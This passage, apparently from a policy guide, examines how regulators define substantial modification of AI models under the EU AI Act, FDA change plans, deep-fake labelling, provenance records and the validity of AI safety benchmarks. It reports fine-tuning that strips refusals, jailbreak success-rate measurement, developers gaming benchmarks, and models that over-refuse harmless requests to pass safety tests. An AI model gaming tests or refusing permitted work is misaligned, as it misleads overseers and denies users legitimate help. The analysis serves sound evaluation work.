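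The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training compute depends on model size as well as the amount of data, so a fixed limit would treat the same change differently in large and small models. With a fraction, a company that retrains the whole model reaches the threshold when it uses about a third as much data as the original developer did, whatever the model's size.

For most models, a company that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

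The threshold does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats the result as the same model however much further training the original developer does. This makes sense in a rule about who is responsible, because the original developer already has a provider's duties, but it would be absurd as a definition of "unmodified".

### Small changes with large effects

A change far below the threshold can still make a model more dangerous. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) reported that a small amount of further training can weaken or remove a model's refusals of harmful requests. The company that used 10²² calculations would therefore have none of a model provider's duties even if its model no longer behaved as it did in the developer's safety tests.

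Developers can change a model with almost no training compute by merging its weights with another model's, connecting it to new tools or rewriting its standing instructions. Small changes can also add up. If five companies in turn each retrain a model with a fifth of its original training compute, together they use as much compute as the original training, but each stays below the threshold if authorities consider each change separately. The EU's limits on the number and size of genetic changes in plants have a similar gap, because breeders can cross exempt plants to combine their changes.

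Compute has advantages as a measure of modification. A company can calculate it before starting work, an authority can check it against bills and logs, and both should get about the same answer. It is also a reasonable proxy for the amount of new data, which the duties on copyright and data summaries cover, but a poor proxy for a change in safety.

A company can repeat the original tests to find out whether safety has changed. If the original model complied with 5 of 500 harmful requests and the fine-tuned one complies with 150, the old safety results no longer apply. If the fine-tuned model complies with only 10, chance could easily explain the difference, so the criterion needs a margin for error and enough test requests. Testing also costs more than reading a bill, and the company may not have access to the original tests.

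The two measures therefore suit different rules. Compute can be used to decide who has to document the data, but anyone who wants to rely on a model's old safety results should have to repeat at least the main tests after any further training. The Commission's guidelines leave some room for this, because the one-third figure is only indicative and removing a model's refusals could count as a significant change in systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the question as one for case-by-case assessment. However, according to the FAQ, companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass one third, so a company below that figure could reasonably object if an authority treated it as a provider.

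### Approving changes in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as food, has another solution for devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again each time. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

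1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the device, and release each update, including the results an update must achieve.
3. **Impact assessment.** It sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how it will control the risks.

Suppose a program finds bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new types of scanner. The manufacturer tests each update on 1,000 scans that show a bleed, and the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90%. An update that finds 930 bleeds passes, because the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points and the lower limit is 91.4%, but one that finds 905 fails because its lower limit is below 89%. The manufacturer needs a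 new application to add tumour detection, however good the results are, because the plan does not cover that use.

If a plan allowed each update to a device to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could make the device five points worse than the original. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to compare the changed device with the unmodified one and to consider the cumulative effect of all the changes.

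The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after they are on sale. Changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A plan to "improve performance using new data" would cover almost anything, so an assessor should accept only changes that come with a test and a limit.

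Even a good plan can fail to cover an update's effects on other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second program from a different vendor uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm afterwards. An update within the first program's approved plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the second program was calibrated to the old scores, and may now fail to raise an alarm for patients who are getting worse. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, although the hospital's system as a whole has become more dangerous. A plan could reduce this danger by requiring manufacturers to warn the makers of connected systems before an update and give them time to test it.

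### When AI has "manipulated" a photograph

The AI Act also requires providers of AI tools that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations that use the tools professionally have a separate duty to visibly label any *deep fake*, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

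Tools do not have to mark a file if they only assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), editing goes beyond the standard kind when it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Suppose a newspaper has a photograph of a mayor speaking to a crowd, and an editor uses an AI tool to change it:

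| Edit | Must the tool mark the file? | Must the newspaper label the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten it slightly and remove dust spots | No | No |
| Extend the sky to fit the page | Probably not | Probably not |
| Remove a passer-by in the distance | Probably not | Probably not |
| Remove a protester beside the mayor | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Double the size of the crowd | Yes | Almost certainly |

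The third and fourth edits use the same function and differ only in their effect on the picture's meaning. An editor can judge that effect, but the tool's provider has to design the marking without knowing who is in the photograph. The provider's safest course is to mark every picture from which a person has been removed, but this makes the marks less informative. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" labels on photographs that people had only retouched, and changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained.

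The Commission's examples help with common cases, but some are debatable. Colourising a black-and-white photograph counts as a minor alteration, although the AI may have to guess the colour of a uniform or a flag. An AI summary must be marked but an AI translation need not be, even though software produced every word of the translation. The translation exemption makes sense if the aim is to preserve meaning, but it will surprise readers who want to know whether a person wrote the text.

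The Commission also reads "existing" in the definition of a deep fake very broadly, so that it can cover a realistic person or event that never existed but plausibly could have. Mayer Brown calls this a considerable extension. The broad reading suits the law's purpose, since a convincing picture of an invented riot can mislead people as badly as an altered picture of a real one. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a court might read "existing" more literally.

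The rules also cover only changes made with AI. If the editor removed the protester by cropping the picture by hand, neither duty would apply, even though readers would be just as misled. A picture that counts as "unmanipulated" under the Act can therefore be dishonest, and newspapers still need their own rules on editing.

*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes a voluntary code, drawn up by independent experts, that companies can follow for marking and labelling. If the Commission has judged such a code adequate, authorities concentrate on whether its signatories follow it. Companies that do not sign have to show that they comply by other means, such as comparing their own measures with those in the code. Signing is therefore attractive in much the same way as following a harmonised standard. Editors must still decide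 for themselves whether removing a particular person changes what a photograph means.

### What a provenance record can show

A *provenance record* describes where a file came from and what people have done to it. The best-known system is Content Credentials, based on a standard from a group of technology and media companies called C2PA. A camera that supports it calculates a hash of each picture and signs the record with a secret key. If an editor brightens the picture in a compatible program, the program adds that step to the record and signs the new version. A reader's software can check the signatures and detect whether anyone has altered the picture since it was last signed.

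A valid record is good evidence of which device or program signed the file and which edits the programs recorded, but not that the scene was real. The mayor could have hired the crowd, or someone could have pointed the camera at a screen showing a generated image. A flaw in the device can also make the signature unreliable. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user got it to sign a picture it had not taken.

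Readers can infer very little from a missing record. Most older cameras never created one, and a screenshot or an upload to a website can remove it. If readers treat pictures without a record as fake, they will reject many genuine ones, including those from witnesses with cheap phones.

The AI Act does not require a full history of the content. The Commission accepts provenance methods as one way to meet the marking duty, alongside others such as *watermarks*, which are signals hidden in the content. If a mark shows only that AI generated or manipulated a picture, the reader can't tell whether the software doubled the crowd or invented the whole scene. A record of edits is more useful for distinguishing the two, provided it survives.

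### "Made without AI"

Some writers and artists want to label their work as human-made. The Not By AI badge is open to anyone who estimates that humans made at least 90% of their content, but that percentage could refer to words, hours of work or ideas. If a novelist takes the whole plot from a chatbot and writes every sentence herself, the book could be 100% human-made measured by words and much less measured by ideas.

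The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. The mark allows tools that check spelling and grammar, so it too depends on a list of changes that do not count. Authors register each book and sign an agreement that a human wrote the text, and readers can look the book up in a public database. The Guild mostly relies on the author's word, but it owns the trademark and can act against misuse. The scheme is weaker than organic certification because nobody inspects how the author worked.

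Software that detects AI writing is a poor substitute for an inspector. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 manuscripts, 500 of which break its rule, with a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 450 manuscripts correctly and 95 wrongly, so about one in six flagged manuscripts follows the rule, and 50 that break it still pass. The publisher could treat a flag as a reason to ask for notes and earlier drafts, but not as proof. Drafts are also imperfect evidence, because an AI agent can produce a convincing series of them.

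Photographers can offer better evidence than authors because the original camera file shows the picture before any editing. World Press Photo, a photojournalism competition, asks for these files for pictures that reach the final stages and compares them with the entries. In 2015 it disqualified a fifth of the pictures in the second-to-last round for breaking its rules on manipulation. A book has no equivalent, so a publisher would do better to make a narrower claim that it can support, such as "the author has declared that no AI generated any of the text; software checked the spelling". If the declaration is false, consumer law on misleading claims can apply, as it does to food labels.

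## Checking that the criterion measures what was meant

A criterion can be clear, cheap to apply and still measure the wrong thing. Training compute, for example, is easy to calculate but a poor guide to whether a modified model has become more dangerous. The degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure is its *validity*, and a drafter can check much of it before anyone relies on the results. The following order starts with the cheapest steps:

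1. Write the definition in ordinary words and show it to people who disagree about the term.
2. Compare every item in the test with the definition, looking for items that don't belong and for things that are missing.
3. Have several raters apply the test to the same 100 or so cases, and measure how far they agree.
4. Run the test on systems that people already know well, alongside other tests of the same quality and of different ones.
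5. Ask someone to try to pass the test without having the quality.
6. Set a date for review, and list the events that would bring it forward.

The fifth step is easy to skip. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a case in which a program that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

### Four levels between a word and a score

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how researchers turn a disputed concept, such as democracy, into a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their framework to AI. The framework has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word, and the *systematised concept* is the explicit definition someone chooses from those meanings. The *measuring instrument* is whatever produces the scores, such as the prompts, the instructions to raters and the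 scoring rules. The *measurements* are the scores themselves.

Suppose two teams test the same chatbot for "harmful output" and apply their tests to the same 1,000 replies about crime:

| Level | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "harmful output" | The same |
| Systematised concept | Text that gives practical help to someone planning a crime | Text that presents a crime as acceptable |
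| Measuring instrument | Former detectives judge whether the reply would help a criminal | Members of the public rate the reply's approval of the crime from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as harmful |
| Measurements | 40 harmful replies | 60 harmful replies |

Only ten replies are on both lists. A dry explanation of how to disable a burglar alarm is only on the first list, and a cheerful poem in praise of arson is only on the second. Better raters would not make the teams' results agree, because each team is measuring what it set out to measure. But if both teams publish their result as the rate of "harmful output", readers will assume that one of the tests is inaccurate.

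MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, scores each reply separately for "enablement" and "legitimization", which are roughly the qualities the two teams measured (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). A separate rule for each type of hazard then determines whether the reply is a violation. A committee that wants to be stricter about self-harm can change the rule for that hazard without changing the scoring guide.

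Wallach and colleagues want people to debate the definition separately from the instrument that measures it. A patient group can object to a definition of "harmful" written in ordinary words, but would struggle to find that definition in the code of a scoring program.

A written definition can still be too loose. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared how AI models applied the social network Bluesky's moderation policy and which rules they cited. Models that reached the same verdict mostly cited the same rules, but the cited rules differed much more when the models disagreed. Often, one model labelled content rude and another considered it safe. Asking raters to name the rule they used is therefore a simple way to find the clause that needs rewriting.

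### Five checks

*Content validity* is the extent to which a test covers the whole concept and nothing else. Wallach et al. give the example of a test that looks for text demeaning social groups by counting patterns such as comparing people to animals or a disease. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns omits slurs, and disabled people might add that it omits calling them "inspirational".

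Tests can also contain items that don't belong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a model could get a bad safety score for giving harmless answers.

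*Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same quality give similar results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often did not, and some pairs ranked the models in partly opposite orders. A developer could therefore pass or fail a criterion on bias depending on which benchmark the drafter named. Either benchmark might be poor, or the two might use different definitions, like those of the two teams. Desai and colleagues could not always tell which, because benchmark authors often describe their concepts too vaguely.

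*Discriminant validity* means that a test doesn't mainly measure something else. One item in BBQ, a benchmark for bias, says roughly that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models in an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks. Some of this overlap may come from general ability, which helps models on almost any test. Even so, a drafter who used the accuracy score would risk rewarding better reasoning as if it were less prejudice. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, which developers report less often.

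*Predictive validity* means that the results match what happens later or elsewhere. Olleja and colleagues checked this for the simulated careful driver by comparing it with people in real near-crashes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested became less safe when people tried to trick it. The ratings may describe ordinary use accurately, but a regulator would be wrong to use them to predict how well the models would resist attackers.

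*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using a test. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave moderation systems 300 social media posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted communities had already judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or had *reclaimed* it, for example to express pride. The systems' verdicts matched those judgments weakly at best, and some did worse than chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. A platform that relied on it would remove posts by some of the people its hate-speech policy was meant to protect.

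WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check chatbot conversations, so this is partly a warning about using a test outside its original setting. The problem is also hard to fix with better wording. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to another system's policy allowing reclaimed slurs, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for insults, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system wrongly flagged fewer posts but became more likely to miss real abuse.

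### How often benchmark authors check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored what it was measuring.

| What the authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence or reasons that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
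| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, including those of "harmlessness". Since 21.8% of the benchmarks had no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none (21.8% + 47.8% × 78.2%).

A benchmark can use a contested definition of "harmless" as long as its author states which meaning is intended, as a drafter should. The missing definitions are a worse problem, because nobody can check a test against a concept that its author never described. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, and those may be better or worse. Its percentages are approximate, because most of the 445 had only one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate when two people independently reviewed a sample of 46.

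### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters each judge 100 chatbot replies and answer "yes" if a reply is harmful:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 60 | 10 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 replies. But each said "yes" 70 times, so they would often have agreed even if they had answered at random in those proportions. Both would have said "yes" to 49% of the replies (0.7 × 0.7) and "no" to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

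(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. The two teams that tested for harmful output gave the same verdict on 920 of their 1,000 replies, including 910 that neither counted as harmful. That is 92% agreement, but chance would have produced 90.5%, so their kappa is only 0.16. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people used a shared decision rubric to label 1,000 AI responses to questions of research integrity. Each pair of raters agreed on a similar share, 90% to 93%, but their kappas were between 0.85 and 0.89 because chance would have produced much less agreement.

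Cohen's kappa applies only when the same two raters sort every item into categories. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger panels and Krippendorff's alpha when ratings are missing or the categories have an order, as on a scale from 1 to 5. In Caban's survey of 55 papers about evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion in the whole field may differ.

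Caban also proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be released. Requiring a higher alpha when errors are more serious is sensible. With a contested term, though, a drafter could reach 0.80 by hiring raters who share the same values. For example, a panel of psychiatrists who all think like Psychiatrist C would agree very well about boundaries.

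### Poor instructions or different values?

Low agreement between raters can come from unclear instructions or from a difference in values. To find out which, a drafter can ask the raters to judge the same replies again a few weeks later without seeing their earlier verdicts. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 replies. If each repeats about 70 of their own verdicts, the instructions are probably unclear or the raters are guessing. If each repeats 95, they are applying two different standards consistently.

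Two raters who are each consistent may still disagree because they understand the instructions differently. For example, only one of them might count a crisis-line number as medical advice. The drafter can ask for their reasons, clarify the instructions and have them rate new replies. If the raters now agree and both consider the verdicts right, the instructions were the problem. If one of them follows the new instructions but thinks they reward the wrong thing, the disagreement is about values. Results should then be reported separately for each standard until someone with authority chooses one.

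### Raters who agree on the wrong thing

Raters may agree with one another and still measure something other than the intended quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined 1,600 summaries of news articles, written by 16 computer systems and rated by two panels, one of three experts and one of five online workers. Ratings were consistent within each panel, but the two panels' ratings were almost unrelated. An AI judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the online workers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

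The online workers' scores varied somewhat with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so anyone who used them to pick the best system would have been choosing more or less at random. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right, and can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the experts, unlike the online workers, had seen one another's scores before their second round. Even so, a criterion that requires an AI judge to "agree with human raters" has to specify which raters.

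AI judges can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used human rights cases, three AI judges agreed moderately about how comprehensive an analysis was (an alpha of 0.41), while three people hardly agreed at all (0.09). Each AI judge's scores were only weakly related to the people's average. The researchers reasonably warn against replacing people with AI judges, but people who agree so little don't provide much of a standard to compare a judge with. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers across the field often validate AI judges against human ratings that nobody has shown to be valid.

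An AI judge can also change over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI judges of essays differed greatly in severity, and that providers sometimes altered or withdrew a model without notice. A drafter can catch such changes by running the judge on the same set of replies every month. If the judge fails 40 of them in May and 55 in June, it has changed, and the June results for new products need correcting.

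### When two scores can be compared

Regulators and customers often want to know which of two systems is safer. A common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which testers get a model to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues show how errors by the judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose testers make 1,000 harmful requests to each system, and 500 succeed in both cases. The judge gives the correct verdict 80% of the time for both, but makes different kinds of mistake. The following error rates reproduce the scores in their example:

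| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Successes the judge recognises | 380 (76%) | 450 (90%) |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 80 (16%) | 150 (30%) |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much worse because the judge more readily labels its replies harmful. This could happen if B writes longer refusals that repeat words from the request. Before using a judge to compare systems, a drafter should have people check samples of its verdicts on each system.

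Attack success rates may measure different things. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for an older one. But according to Chouldechova and colleagues, the new attack was counted as successful if any of 392 replies to a request was harmful, while the older one was judged on a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent one model a different set of harmful requests, using no attack method, and collected 50 replies to each. 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. A criterion such as "an attack success rate below 5%" therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts.

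### Gaming a published threshold

A published threshold gives developers a target. Suppose a standard lets fall detectors miss 4% of staged falls, and a regulator later finds 30 products that miss between 3.5% and 4% but only three that miss between 4% and 4.5%. Some companies may have improved their detectors enough to pass, as the standard intended. Others may have tuned their detectors to the particular falls in the test, or repeated the test until they passed. A detector with a 50% chance of passing each time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the rules should require companies to report every attempt.

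AI developers have similar temptations. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the benchmark results for Meta's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. It also describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The funding was secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained on them, though this doesn't show that it had.

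Testing on items that developers have never seen helps to separate real improvement from preparation for the test. If a detector misses 4% of the published falls and 9% of new ones, its maker has probably tuned it to the published ones. For AILuminate, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* bar companies from publicising unofficial results, so they cannot advertise a good score on the practice set. Private prompts can leak or become familiar through repeated use, so the organiser has to replace some of them regularly.

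A developer can also meet a criterion by making the system worse at something the criterion doesn't measure. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous. If a rule limits only harmful replies, the easiest way to comply is to refuse more requests of every kind. The drafter should therefore also limit how often the system refuses harmless requests.

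Some harmful cases fall just short of a threshold even when no one is gaming it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes software that scores posts for different kinds of content and acts when a score exceeds a fixed threshold. The software treated harmful posts that narrowly missed the threshold the same as posts that scored 0.10. If people reviewed cases within a set distance of the threshold, they would catch some of these, and developers would have less reason to aim for a score that only just complies.

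### After the criterion takes effect

Some effects appear only when people use a system. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give the example of a railway company that wants AI to rank job applicants. Its managers might ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, and whether staff rely on it so much that they lose their own skills. Testers can examine the rankings before the company buys the tool, but they have to watch recruiters at work to answer those questions.

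The drafter can make monitoring more useful by writing down beforehand what the test predicts. If a detector missed 4% of staged falls, it should miss about 4% of real ones. If carers' records show that it missed 10%, either the staged falls were too easy to detect or homes differ from the laboratory. The committee should then change the test, even if every product still passes it.

A review date makes someone look at these results. Events such as a new attack method, a change to the AI judge or a widening gap between scores on public and private items should also trigger an early review. MLCommons recommends that international standards set broad objectives and that benchmarks, which can change much faster, supply the detailed measures. This keeps tests up to date, but a benchmark organisation could gradually change what "safe" means without going back to the committee that agreed the objective.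 Changes to the definition should therefore need the same approval as the original, while new prompts and better judges should not.

Whenever the test changes, someone should run the old and new versions on the same systems. If five out of 20 systems get a different verdict, readers need to know that before they compare this year's certificates with last year's. Even if a test measures exactly what its authors intended, the standard built around it may achieve very little. A report from NIST, the American standards institute, sketches a way to evaluate whether an AI standard achieves its wider goals, such as reducing harm and encouraging innovation.

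### Valid by whose definition?

All these checks seem to depend on people agreeing about what the test should measure. A critic could argue that if people disagree about what "harmful" means, there is nothing to check the test against, and calling the test valid only gives one side's definition scientific authority.

Most of the checks need only a written definition, though, and people can check whether a test matches a definition even if they reject that definition. Psychiatrist A could confirm that a test reliably detects whether a reply reminds the user that it came from an AI, while thinking that such reminders shouldn't affect the score. Some tests also fail under every definition anyone would defend. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine counting a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", a precise test that people could reject without a theory of harm.

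The critic is right that no correlation can settle a dispute over the definition itself, such as whether calling disabled people "inspirational" demeans them, or whether praise for arson is as harmful as instructions for committing it. A drafter should therefore claim only that a test is valid for a named definition and purpose, and say who chose them.

The drafter can also run the test under each of the main definitions to see how much the dispute matters. Suppose the two teams test 50 chatbots, and 35 pass under both definitions and eight fail under both. The result then depends on the definition of "harmful" for only seven chatbots, and the authority can examine those individually while the argument continues.
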